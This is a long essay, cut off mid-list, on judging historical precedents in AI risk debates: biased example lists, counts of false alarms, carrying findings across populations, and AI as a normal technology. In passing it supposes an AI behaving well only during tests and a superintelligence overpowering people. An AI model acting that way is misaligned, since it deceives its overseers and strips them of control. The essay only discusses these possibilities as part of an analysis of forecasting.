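Suppose 40 technologies drew serious warnings, and someone names five that proved harmless. We want to know whether 70% of the 40 were harmless (28 of them) or only 30% (12 of them). If the person drew the five at random, the evidence for 70% over 30% is the number of ways to choose five technologies from 28, divided by the number of ways to choose five from 12:

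98,280 / 792 ≈ 124

Suppose someone lists five harmless examples from a set of 40 historical cases, and we want to know whether 70% or 30% of the set were harmless. If the five were picked at random, they favour 70% by about 124 to 1. If the person searched all 40 for harmless cases, they could have found five either way, so the examples favour neither figure.

Now suppose the person went through the technologies in random order and stopped at the fifth harmless one. The value of the examples depends on how many technologies the person went through.

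| Technologies examined | What the search favours |
|---|---|
| 5 | 70% harmless, by 124 to 1 |
| 7 | 70% harmless, by 22 to 1 |
| 10 | Neither |
| 12 | 30% harmless, by 12 to 1 |

The same five examples can support either side, and few authors report the number that would tell us which.

Allowing for the possibility that an author chose examples at random strengthens the evidence less than one might expect. Suppose you think it equally likely that the author drew the five at random and that they searched all 40 for harmless ones. The examples then favour 70% by only 1.15 to 1. A full search is certain to produce five harmless technologies, while a random draw would do so only 15% of the time even if 70% were harmless, so the list is evidence of a search. Even if you were 95% confident before seeing the list that the draw was random, the examples would favour 70% by less than 4 to 1.

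A motivated search is still useful evidence if the author reports everything it found. An optimist who went through all 40 technologies and found only five harmless ones has shown that the other 35 were not clearly harmless, which is good evidence for the pessimists.

### The argument from false alarms

In a June 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the fear of AI a moral panic. Many of the start-ups he invests in depend on AI (Fortune, 2023). Andreessen writes that "every new technology that matters" has set off such a panic, and names electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). His evidence is the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper clippings about the dangers of new inventions.

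If every important technology sets off a panic, then a panic is equally likely whether or not the danger is real, and the panic over AI is no evidence either way about whether AI is dangerous. We would have to rely on how often important technologies do serious harm, which a list of panics doesn't show. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen accepts that new technologies have often done harm, and that many of the harmful ones also brought great benefits. Cars, which are on his own list, didn't destroy society, but anyone who warned that they would kill a great many people was right.

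Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument that month in Toronto, where he debated against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). He said that Socrates had feared writing would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church had feared it would lose control of dogma because of printing, and that people had thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. He also mentioned the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing, which by some accounts hastened the empire's decline.

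These examples are evidence for different things. The fear about trains was wrong. The Church's fear was largely right, because printing helped to spread the Reformation. The Ottoman example is about the harm done by banning a technology, which could be serious even if the fears behind the ban were sound.

LeCun's opponent, Yoshua Bengio, said that AI was unusual because it might design improved copies of itself. LeCun answered that people had said the same about computers 50 years earlier. But that earlier warning was about future machines, so the computers of the 1970s could not have proved it right or wrong. Andreessen also says that the current panic about AI is not the first. An earlier warning about the same technology counts as a false alarm only if it gave a date that has passed.

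Critics also object that this argument suffers from survivorship bias, because the technologies people think of first are the ones still in use. When a warning proves right, people often abandon the technology, as they did with passenger airships and some food additives. Suppose half of the 40 technologies were harmful and people gave up 15 of those 20. Only 5 of the 25 still in use, or 20%, would be harmful. Someone who chose examples at random from those 25 would greatly underestimate how often technologies are harmful, even without looking for false alarms.

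The objection shows that the list is poor evidence, but not that AI is dangerous. A pessimist who listed airships, thalidomide and leaded petrol would make the same mistake in reverse.

The objection doesn't apply to another of LeCun's arguments. In an interview published by The Hub, he compares making AI safe to making turbojets safe, and says that demanding safety before anyone has invented human-level AI is like demanding safe turbojets in 1930. He is arguing that engineers learn to make a technology safe as they build it, and a single well-documented history can support a claim about a mechanism like this. Its weak point is the assumption that people will still be able to correct early failures. His opponents doubt this, and more examples of silly fears would not help to settle it.

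### Disruptions that became governable

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) gives a more careful optimistic list. It argues that past upheavals "eventually became governable through new norms and institutions". The cases are the events that came closest to a singularity, a break so sharp that familiar laws and institutions stop working. They are the invention of writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange (the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492), the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet.

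Choosing the most severe upheavals is a better rule than choosing the ones that ended well, but Makrehchi's way of scoring them has two problems. "Eventually" has no time limit, so an upheaval that nobody has brought under control can always count as one that people will control later. The score also depends on whose institutions count. Makrehchi writes that evolving states and markets absorbed the Columbian Exchange, but the Aztec and Inca states did not survive it. If only the institutions that remain are counted, a list will nearly always show that institutions cope.

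Even if all seven cases were successes and a random sample of great upheavals, as many as 35% of such upheavals could still be ungovernable, at the usual 95% confidence level. Makrehchi doesn't claim that AI will be safe, and warns that its most extreme effects may not be governable even if its typical ones are. Makrehchi proposes watching AI itself for signs of a break, such as harms that grow faster than the ability to oversee them.

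### Thirteen risks and their precedents

James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* has a much longer list for the other side. It describes thirteen ways a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could cause a catastrophe, and gives precedents for each. The essay aims to answer people who dismiss such worries as fearmongering by showing that these worries "track recurring failure modes in our world". Miller includes each precedent because a similar pattern has already caused serious harm.

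This openly selects cases by their outcome, but that suits an essay meant to show that such failures are possible. One of the thirteen risks is that people will recognise an AI as unsafe but depend on it too much to switch it off. Miller's precedent is the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs almost all large-scale internet traffic. Its designers gave it no built-in security in 1989, and engineers have had to patch it ever since because turning it off would halt the internet. If this account is right, people don't always replace a system once they know it is unsafe.

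In places, though, Miller makes claims about frequency that the list can't support. Miller writes that revolutionary movements "almost always" discover that their most urgent task is to grab power, and cites the Jacobins, the Bolsheviks, the Chinese Communists, Castro's Cuba and Iran in 1979. All five won power, so a movement that didn't seek it could not have made the list. In the conclusion, Miller writes that people are taking on roles that history has shown to be "fatally exposed", but we can't tell how exposed those roles are without the cases in which the weaker side held out.

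Successful defences are easy to find, sometimes in the histories Miller uses. Miller cites the East India Company's rise to power in India, but the company also went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, lost, and had to pay a fine and ask for pardon. Miller also cites the European partition of Africa, during which Ethiopia defeated an Italian army in 1896 and kept its independence for another 40 years. In reply to a comment, Miller agreed that the essay would have been stronger with examples of successful defences.

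Miller mentions rabbits in Australia and brown tree snakes in Guam as small introductions that led to ecological dominance. We can't tell from a list of successful invaders how often this happens, because the list leaves out the species that didn't become dominant, and there may be many of them. An old rule of thumb in ecology is that about one in ten introduced species establishes itself in the wild and about one in ten of those becomes a pest, or one in 100 overall. Later studies found much higher rates for birds and mammals, so the rule may not fit the animals Miller has in mind.

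Miller also says that the essay could not have been written without extensive help from AI. When finding precedents took months of reading, a long list was at least a hint that such precedents were common. With AI, anyone can now collect dozens for either side in an afternoon, so the length of a list is very little evidence of how common they are.

### Counting the false alarms

Advocates on both sides would do better to use a count that includes both successes and failures. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that stories convey risks well but are bad for prediction, because most are too specific to be probable. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects reference classes for an AI catastrophe so that a forecast doesn't have to rely on one favourite analogy. Researchers have counted actual cases of warnings about technology in general.

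The best-known count comes from the European Environment Agency. Its first report on early warnings, in 2001, contained only cases in which governments had failed to act on a danger. The editors had invited industry to submit cases of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second report, Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases by searching the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

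They then checked each case. It counted as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. For that evidence, they relied first on reviews by international bodies, then on reviews by national bodies, then on journal articles.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
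| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| People raised an alarm but nobody regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulators acted on a false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were cancer warnings on the sweetener saccharin, America's long reluctance to allow irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a blight returned. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had already reported the same four in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

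These numbers are a good reason to distrust lists of false alarms, since about a third of the alleged ones were real dangers by this standard. But 4 out of 88 is not the rate at which precaution proves needless, because the 88 cases are alleged false alarms, not a sample of regulations. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with neglected dangers. Their evidence is weak, because the agency's earlier report deliberately collected neglected dangers, and they counted the two kinds of mistake differently.

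The result also depends on the question. Andreessen's argument is about fears, whether or not they led to regulation, so the 11 unregulated alarms are relevant to it. If all 11 were false, there would be 15 false alarms and 28 real risks. False alarms would then make up 35% of those 43 cases, instead of 4.5% of the original 88. The 35% figure is probably too high, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

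Hansen and Tickner's review also can't show whether people's fears were in proportion to the danger. It counts acid rain as a real risk because an official assessment found damage to some highly sensitive forests in the eastern United States. The same assessment found no known harm to most forests. Someone who said in the 1980s that the fear was exaggerated could have been right, even though the review correctly calls the risk real.

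Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the reviewers called many uncertain risks real without evidence of harm. The reviewers sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as the true value, or a statistical association as proof of a cause. Cambridge Network published a separate criticism of the definition of a false positive, which excludes any scare that did not lead to regulation. Cox's objection mostly casts doubt on the 28, since a risk that nobody has demonstrated belongs with the uncertain cases until there is good evidence that it doesn't exist. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they list their verdict on all 88, so critics can dispute particular cases and recount.

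#### When a false alarm was still worth acting on

A warning can deserve a response even if it turns out to be false. In January 1976, a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. The strain resembled the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. The US government set out to vaccinate everyone and reached 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. By December, doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was several times more common among the vaccinated.

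The programme cost about $225 million, including lawsuits. The 1957 flu pandemic had cost the country about $7 billion. On money alone, vaccination was worthwhile if it had more than about a 3% chance of preventing a pandemic like that one, so the policy would still break even if about 30 out of 31 such alarms were false. A high rate of false alarms is therefore weak evidence against taking precautions when the possible loss is very large, but much better evidence against the claim that disaster is nearly certain.

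#### A list made before the answers were known

In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur asks how to tell early whether to take a warning seriously. He examined 31 public controversies over technology and health from 1948 to 1971. According to the review in Resources, 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not. If we treat the 31 as a random sample, the share of valid warnings is between about 41% and 74%.

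This count is smaller than the European one, but its design is better for estimating how often warnings are right. Another researcher, Edward Lawless, had compiled the cases for a book published in 1977, when it was still unknown whether many of the warnings were right, so neither he nor Mazur could easily have picked them for how they turned out. Only controversial cases were included, though, so we can learn little from the result about warnings that nobody noticed.

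Mazur found that valid warnings more often came from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions than from campaigners or government officials. They were also more likely to appear on their own than in the middle of other health scares. But warnings that the press or the sources had hyped were just as likely to be valid as the rest. This bears on Andreessen's argument because it suggests that hysteria about a technology isn't evidence either way about whether the danger is real.

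The two counts overlap but classify some cases differently. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur for seven of their 88 alleged false alarms, and judge that two of these, mercury in fish and the flavouring MSG, were real risks.

### Selection among arguments

People can pick arguments as selectively as examples. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) worries that a small, able community has spent years developing arguments that AI could destroy humanity, while no comparable group has worked on the case against. A fair-minded newcomer would find the case for the risk more impressive even if the truth lay in between. Sempere thinks the risk is important but objects to treating it as almost certain.

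Suppose each side draws on arguments of the same average quality, and their apparent strength follows a bell curve. If one side examines 100 arguments and the other examines ten, the first side's best argument will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.5 for the second. The side with more people looking for arguments will therefore tend to win the debate, even if its case is no better.

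The people who hear out an argument are self-selected too. Suppose a case for AI risk has five steps, each step persuades 70% of the people who hear it, and people stop listening at the first step they reject. Only about 17% will get through all five. They will notice that everyone else who got through the whole case accepts it, and that each sceptic got stuck at a step most people find convincing. Both observations would be true even if the conclusion were false.

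Which side has more people searching for examples depends on the question. Sempere is writing about the risk of extinction, but companies and investors have money to spend on arguing against AI regulation. Hansen and Tickner report that some industries have recruited scientists and media experts to cast doubt on the risks of their products.

The main reply is that knowing how people found an argument can't replace reading it. Defenders of evolution have also put far more effort into their case than most of their critics have, and they are right. After years of debate, the thousandth argument is less likely to change anyone's mind than the tenth, so a small group of critics may already have found the best objections. If they have, a reader can examine those objections directly instead of guessing what a larger group would have found.

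This reply is strongest for arguments that a reader can check. A valid proof is just as valid if its author tried 100 others first. But much of the case about AI, on both sides, rests on judgements about what is plausible, and the number of attempts matters more for these. If half of the variance in apparent strength comes from readers' misjudgements, the best of 100 arguments will seem to be 2.5 standard deviations above average but will really be only about 1.25 above. It makes sense to discount a polished argument most at the steps one can't verify, and to spend some time trying to build the best case against it.

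### Questions to put to any list

If an author doesn't say how many cases they searched to find their examples, it is safest to assume a full search and treat the list as proof only that such cases exist. A reader can also spend 20 minutes looking for examples of the opposite. If those are just as easy to find, the original list doesn't show which kind is more common.

One way to judge a list is by the rule used to choose its cases. A good rule could have admitted cases that hurt the author's argument. For example, the rule "every new technology that matters" would require an optimist to include nuclear weapons and leaded petrol as well as radio.

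*Which cases did the author drop, and why?* An author who has searched thoroughly should be able to name a few cases that contradict their conclusion. If they dropped those cases for being too small or too long ago, they should apply the same test to the cases they kept. An optimist who dismisses airships as obsolete, for instance, should also drop the fear that train passengers would suffocate as an example.

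## Carrying a historical finding over to AI

Even a list of cases that passes all these checks describes only the past. Suppose a fair count shows that new technologies did serious harm in 40% of the countries that adopted them quickly. Anyone who applies that figure to AI assumes that AI will behave like those technologies, and most people who argue from history never state that assumption.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) suggest a reason for this silence in *External Validity*, a paper on when a causal finding from one population holds in another. Researchers look careful when they list threats (reasons a result might not carry over), but they invite criticism when they state the assumptions under which it would. They therefore prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". In debates about AI, people tend to list threats when they dislike a precedent and leave their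 assumptions unstated when they like it.

### Two conditions

Allcott, who found that the first ten energy-saving trials were a poor guide to the next 101, states the conditions formally. Let D be 1 for a past case and 0 for a case in the target. Let Z be the recorded circumstances of each case, such as how strong its institutions are. Y(1) is the outcome a case would have with the causal factor and Y(0) the outcome without it, so the effect is Y(1) − Y(0).

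The first condition, external unconfoundedness, is

D ⊥ Y(1) − Y(0), given Z

where ⊥ means "is unrelated to". Among cases with the same recorded circumstances, the effect must not depend on whether a case belongs to the past or to the target. In other words, there is no unmeasured difference that changes the effect. AI can differ from cars in a thousand other ways without breaking this condition.

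The second condition, external overlap, is

0 < P(D = 1, given Z = z) < 1

for every set of circumstances z found in the target. The left half matters most here. If the target includes countries with weak institutions and a fast-moving technology, some past cases must have had both.

If both conditions hold and the historical finding was sound, the effect in the target is an average of the effects found under each set of past circumstances, weighted by how common those circumstances are in the target. The energy-saving trials failed the first condition despite having detailed household records, and historians of technology have much patchier records.

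### Reweighting the past

Pearl and Bareinboim write the weighted average as

P′(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P′(z)

The sum runs over all values of z, and the prime marks the target. do(x) means that somebody brings X about rather than merely observing it. In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the same treatment would do in New York, where people are older. They weight the result for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population.

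The same calculation works for countries. Suppose fast adoption of a technology led to serious harm in 20% of countries with strong institutions and 60% of countries with weak ones, and that the past cases were split evenly between the two. In the target, 80% of countries have strong institutions.

- Past: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%
- Target: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%

Citing 40% would overstate the risk even though every historical figure was right. If only 20% of the target countries had strong institutions, the risk would be 52%, and 40% would understate it.

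The 28% is the rate of harm under fast adoption, and it may include harm that would have happened anyway. If 10% of each kind of country would have suffered such harm without fast adoption, then fast adoption raises the rate by 18 percentage points in the target and raised it by 30 in the past.

### Where reweighting goes wrong

The formula gives a wrong answer if Z is only a proxy for the variable that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that the researchers have recorded people's language skills but not their age. Language skills don't affect how anyone responds to the treatment, but they are correlated with age, which does. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers just learn the language younger, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting it by language skills would make it wrong.

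Strong institutions could be a stand-in of this kind. Suppose the real protection comes from officials who understand the technology, and harm follows in 10% of countries that have such officials and 70% of those that don't. In the past, five in six countries with strong institutions had them, compared with one in six countries with weak institutions. This produces the 20% and 60% in the example. But AI may be harder to understand. If only half of the countries with strong institutions have officials who understand AI, and none of the others do, the two rates become 40% and 70%. The target's rate is then 46%, not 28%. More past data on institutions and harm would not have revealed the problem, because both explanations fit the same figures.

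Another error is to use today's weights when the technology changes the circumstances. The right weights are the ones that hold after adoption. If 80% of countries have strong institutions today but only 50% do after AI weakens some of them, the rate of harm goes back up to 40%. Drago and Laine's intelligence curse is a prediction of this kind of change, so anyone who accepts it should take less comfort from how strong institutions are now.

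The formula can't produce an estimate where overlap fails. Suppose that 30% of the target countries will rely on AI to supervise AI, and that no country in the past used a technology to supervise that same technology. The formula needs a rate of harm for these countries, but there are no historical cases from which to estimate one. If the other 70% divide four to one between strong and weak institutions, they contribute 19.6 percentage points to the overall rate (0.56 × 20% + 0.14 × 60%). The new group could add anything from 0 to 30 points, so the overall rate is between about 20% and 50%. Studying more countries of the old kinds can't narrow this range much. If every target country belongs to the new group, the range is 0 to 100%.

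### Naming the relation that does the work

Many arguments about AI rest on a single precedent, which is too little data for any formula. They are arguments by analogy, and philosophers have studied what makes such arguments good or bad. Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), discusses Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

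The philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in a table with one column for each thing compared. Horizontal relations are similarities between the columns, such as Earth and Mars both having moons. Vertical relations are connections between features within a column, such as any link between having a moon and supporting life. Reid gave many horizontal relations but said little about the vertical ones. Hesse required the vertical relation to be causal. Bartha's theory similarly requires the arguer to state how the known features produce or predict the inferred one, and then to check that no known difference breaks the connection.

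John Stuart Mill was more permissive, and thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant made the conclusion a little more probable. On his view, a long list of similarities between AI and nuclear weapons is already some evidence. Hesse's rule seems better for this subject, because people on either side can easily add to a list of similarities or differences.

Courts face this problem when they decide whether a precedent applies to a new case. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The customer had no chance to inspect the contents first. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair had made a lift collapse. But another court refused to apply it to a defective crane, because the injured workman had been able to examine the crane and knew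 about the defects. The courts treated the lift like the bottle, even though a lift is much more like a crane, because the decisions depended on whether there had been a chance to inspect.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known comparison between AI and earlier technologies is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It treats AI as a normal technology, a category that includes even electricity and the internet, rather than as "akin to a separate species". Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

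Their argument holds up well under Hesse's test because it has a vertical relation. Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, separate the invention of a method from the products that use it, the first users' experiments and the later adaptation of whole organisations. Each stage has its own speed limit. The electrification of factories is the main precedent:

| | Electricity in factories | AI in organisations |
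|---|---|---|
| Known | Electric motors worked well long before most factories depended on them | AI models do well on tests before most organisations depend on them |
| Relation | Owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around the motors | Organisations will gain little until they rebuild their work around AI |
| Result | The large gains took about 40 years | The large gains will take decades (inferred) |

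The middle row carries the argument. If it holds, it hardly matters that AI is software and electricity isn't.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since defended and refined the idea. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) says that the pace of transformation will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI's abilities improve. It criticises many AI company leaders for expecting superintelligence to remove such obstacles. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) makes the narrower claim that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". That could be true even if AI's later effects turned out to be unprecedented.

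*AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but argues that it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. That much is right, since a technology that will eventually do everything could also start slowly. But the electricity comparison predicts delay from a cause of delay, rather than inferring continuity from gradual effects, so it is more useful to ask whether that cause is still present.

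theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, addresses that question. The essay argues that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI can go on acquiring abilities until it can do everything a person can. It suggests how this might happen: companies pay people to record themselves doing a task, then train the next model on the recordings. If that works for every task, it works for managing, checking and reorganising too, and the middle row of the table no longer applies. This is a real difference, but it doesn't settle the timing. An AI that could reorganise a hospital would still need the hospital's owners to let it, and laws, contracts and construction would take time as well.

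### Cheaper models and slower software

Recent data support both sides, partly because they measure different stages. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

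They estimate that this is four times faster than the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing, six times faster than for computing and 54 times faster than for electricity in the century before 1973. If those multiples compare exponential rates, as is usual for such trends, electricity got only about 5% cheaper each year.

The exact rate of price decline is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about threefold to 24-fold a year on two mathematics tests, and much higher for some kinds of model. Roodman and Bye find that the decline slows from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to about fivefold two years later. Nils Lehr, one of their readers, asked how much of the fall reflects investors covering losses. But even the lowest of these rates is far outside the range for electricity, so overlap fails for any argument in which price determined the pace.

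The price of electricity may not have determined how fast factories adopted it, though. Suppose a piece of work costs $100, $20 for AI and $80 for people to check the result. Making the AI 13 times cheaper would cut the total by only 18%, and making it free would cut it by 20%. If adoption was slow because rebuilding factories was expensive, the price of electricity is the wrong thing to compare, and the 13-fold figure does little to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

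The best evidence on the later stages comes from programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases. MIT Sloan's article on the study, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), adds that app stores received more new releases without a matching rise in downloads.

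Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. People still have to review changes and decide what to release, and extra code is a poor substitute for their time. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when one input can't replace the other at all and infinite when it can do so perfectly. The estimate here is 0.25. For a single stage that gives equal weight to AI's output A and human effort H, this implies

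output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Both inputs start at 1. Raising A to 2.8, the increase in commits, raises output by 24%, and raising it indefinitely raises output by only 26%. But if AI multiplied the human part by 2.8 as well, output would also rise 2.8-fold. The equal weights are an assumption made for illustration, but the result shows that the dispute is about whether people will keep doing the last stage. Almost any improvement in AI adds little while they do, and this limit disappears once they stop.

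So far the limit seems to hold. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, so a bit more than a quarter of the gain in commits carried through to releases. With all the tools together, the share was a sixth. One would expect the share to fall if the human stages stayed much the same while AI got better at writing code, although the estimates suggest that the newer agents already help at some later stages. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, in November 2026 the group tested six models, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for employees.

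Applying these findings to the wider economy requires a separate argument. Demirer and colleagues warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI and that their figures may not apply elsewhere. Hospitals and courts require more human checking than app stores do, which would tighten the bottleneck. A company that answers customers' emails may need less checking.

### Whether a normal technology is a safe one

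Some people are reassured when AI is called a "normal" technology, while others reply that normal technologies have done enormous harm. Early farmers were often less healthy than the foragers before them, disease killed large numbers of people in Britain's industrial towns, and factories supplied the weapons for two world wars.

This reply doesn't challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, which is about speed, but it is a good answer to anyone who concludes that slow change is safe. Slow change gives people time to respond, but they may not use it. American drivers, for example, could buy leaded petrol for about 70 years.

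Harmful precedents have to meet the same standard as comforting ones. People died in industrial towns largely because they lived close together and drank dirty water. AI doesn't crowd people into towns, so that mechanism doesn't carry over. Industry also made war deadlier by letting governments arm and supply far more soldiers. AI could also add to what an army can do, so that precedent deserves more weight.

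Vaccines and sewers saved lives almost from the start, so early harm is not a general rule either. One plausible explanation is that technologies that meet a need directly tend to help at once, while those that shift power between groups often hurt many people first. AI belongs to both groups, because it can find drugs and can also replace workers. Farming's bad period lasted thousands of years, and industry's lasted about a century. It is even riskier to extend that trend and predict a very short bad period for AI, because any number of curves fit two cases.

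### When "AI is different" is a fair objection

Believers in AI risk can answer any of these comparisons by saying that AI is different. AgentMa (2026) argues in *But AI is Different* that they use this reply to escape all historical evidence. For example, when someone points out that rulers have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, they answer that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. AgentMa describes three ways of making the belief immune to evidence: placing AI outside every reference class, assuming that enough intelligence removes any obstacle, and describing the future system so vaguely that believers can say it differs in whatever way they need.

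A reader, Vivek S, answered that history is a good guide to how AI will spread but a poor one to whether it will automate all mental work. Television and the telephone didn't, but nobody could have explained how they would, whereas the mechanism for AI is much clearer. This is a better objection than the ones AgentMa attacks because Vivek S specifies how AI differs and what that difference changes. AgentMa is right that a belief that no observation could change isn't worth much as a forecast. But a lack of precedents is no evidence that a danger is small, since it may simply mean that overlap has failed.

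Pearl and Bareinboim offer a way to judge the objection that AI is too different for a historical finding to apply. They draw a causal graph and mark each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations, here the historical case and AI. Leaving a variable unmarked is a claim that its mechanism is the same in both. The objector should be able to name the variable that needs a mark. If they can't, they are in effect marking every variable, and then no historical finding carries over, including those from precedents they favor.

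If a superintelligence is too alien for us to learn from the history of slavery, we can't take reassurance from the centuries in which slaveholders kept control, or alarm from the Haitian Revolution, in which enslaved people overthrew their rulers. A more specific objection can favour one side. Slaveholders usually kept control because they were better armed and organised than the people they enslaved, and a superintelligence might have both advantages over us. This objection weakens the reassuring precedent but not the alarming one, and it is fair as long as the person making it has tested both precedents in the same way.

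The next table does this for several differences that people mention.

| Difference | Mechanism it would change | Precedent it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| AI may be able to review and manage work as well as do it | People slow down adoption | Electricity's slow spread (comforting) |
| AI may replace soldiers and police | Rulers need people in order to stay in power | Oman's generosity (comforting) |
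| Developers can test and retrain an AI before releasing it | Defenders know little about a newcomer | Cortés and Pizarro (alarming) |
| AI carries no diseases | Epidemics weaken the defenders | Cortés and Pizarro (alarming) |
| AI is unprecedented | None stated | All of them or none |

Each of the first four could be wrong. For instance, much of the third would fail if an AI behaved well only during tests. But people can use evidence to argue about these four, which they can't do with the last. Some differences make a precedent more useful, as Hatz argues about nuclear history.

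It helps if the person who claims that AI differs from a historical case also says what evidence would count against the claim. If AI is about to take over the stages of programming that humans still do, releases should start to rise nearly as fast as commits. If AI does most of the reviewing and releases are still rising much more slowly than commits some years later, something other than a shortage of human reviewers was holding software back, and electricity will look like a better precedent than it does now.

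## A complete example on whether states will restrain a militarily useful technology

Choosing cases by a written rule takes much longer than citing the first precedent that comes to mind, so a reader may fairly ask whether it improves predictions. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a simple version of this method by asking experts to predict how eight real conflicts had ended, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a standoff between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts and excluded eight answers from experts who recognised the conflict anyway.

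Green and Armstrong suspected that people usually stop searching once they find an analogy that supports what they already expect. In an earlier version of the paper (2004), they describe how American officials approved an oil refinery in Maine after looking at one comparable port, Milford Haven in Wales. The port had not operated long enough to show whether it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

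In the experiment, some experts picked the most likely of three to six possible outcomes. Others listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched each one's outcome to one of the options. Green and Armstrong then took the option matched to the highest-rated conflict as that expert's forecast.

| Source of the forecast | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
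| Chance | – | 28% |
| Experts without structured analogies | 106 | 32% |
| Experts' own predictions after listing analogies | 94 | 42% |
| Outcome of the expert's closest analogy | 97 | 46% |
| The same, for experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

In 22 forecasts, experts overrode their own analogies and were right 25% of the time. They would have been right 45% of the time if they had followed the closest analogy. This is a good reason to decide in advance how to derive the forecast from the cases.

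The study covers only eight conflicts, though, and the 60% comes from just 23 forecasts, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random, and people who can recall two similar conflicts may just be better forecasters. Konstantinos Nikolopoulos and colleagues later tested the method on forecasts of the impact of unusual events and reported a smaller gain, of 8.4% over unaided judgement. Group discussion helped much more in their study, whereas Green and Armstrong found that collaboration made no difference. Neither study tested rules for choosing cases, since the experts could list any analogies they liked.

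### The claim and the rule for choosing cases

Suppose someone claims that major powers will keep a binding limit on a military use of AI. Nobody could prove this wrong unless the person specified which powers, by when and for how long. A testable version is that the United States, China and Russia will all accept a legally binding limit on some military use of AI by the end of 2036, and will then keep it for at least 20 years.

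The claim has two parts, since the powers have to agree on a limit before they can keep it. We need past negotiations, including those that failed, to judge whether they will agree, and past limits that took effect to judge whether they would keep one.

For past limits, Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, provide a good starting list. Their survey covers 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster bombs. It gives the date, legal status, type and success of each. A limit belongs in the population if it meets three conditions:

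1. It dates from 1868 or later, when states began to make general treaties about weapons.
2. It was legally binding.
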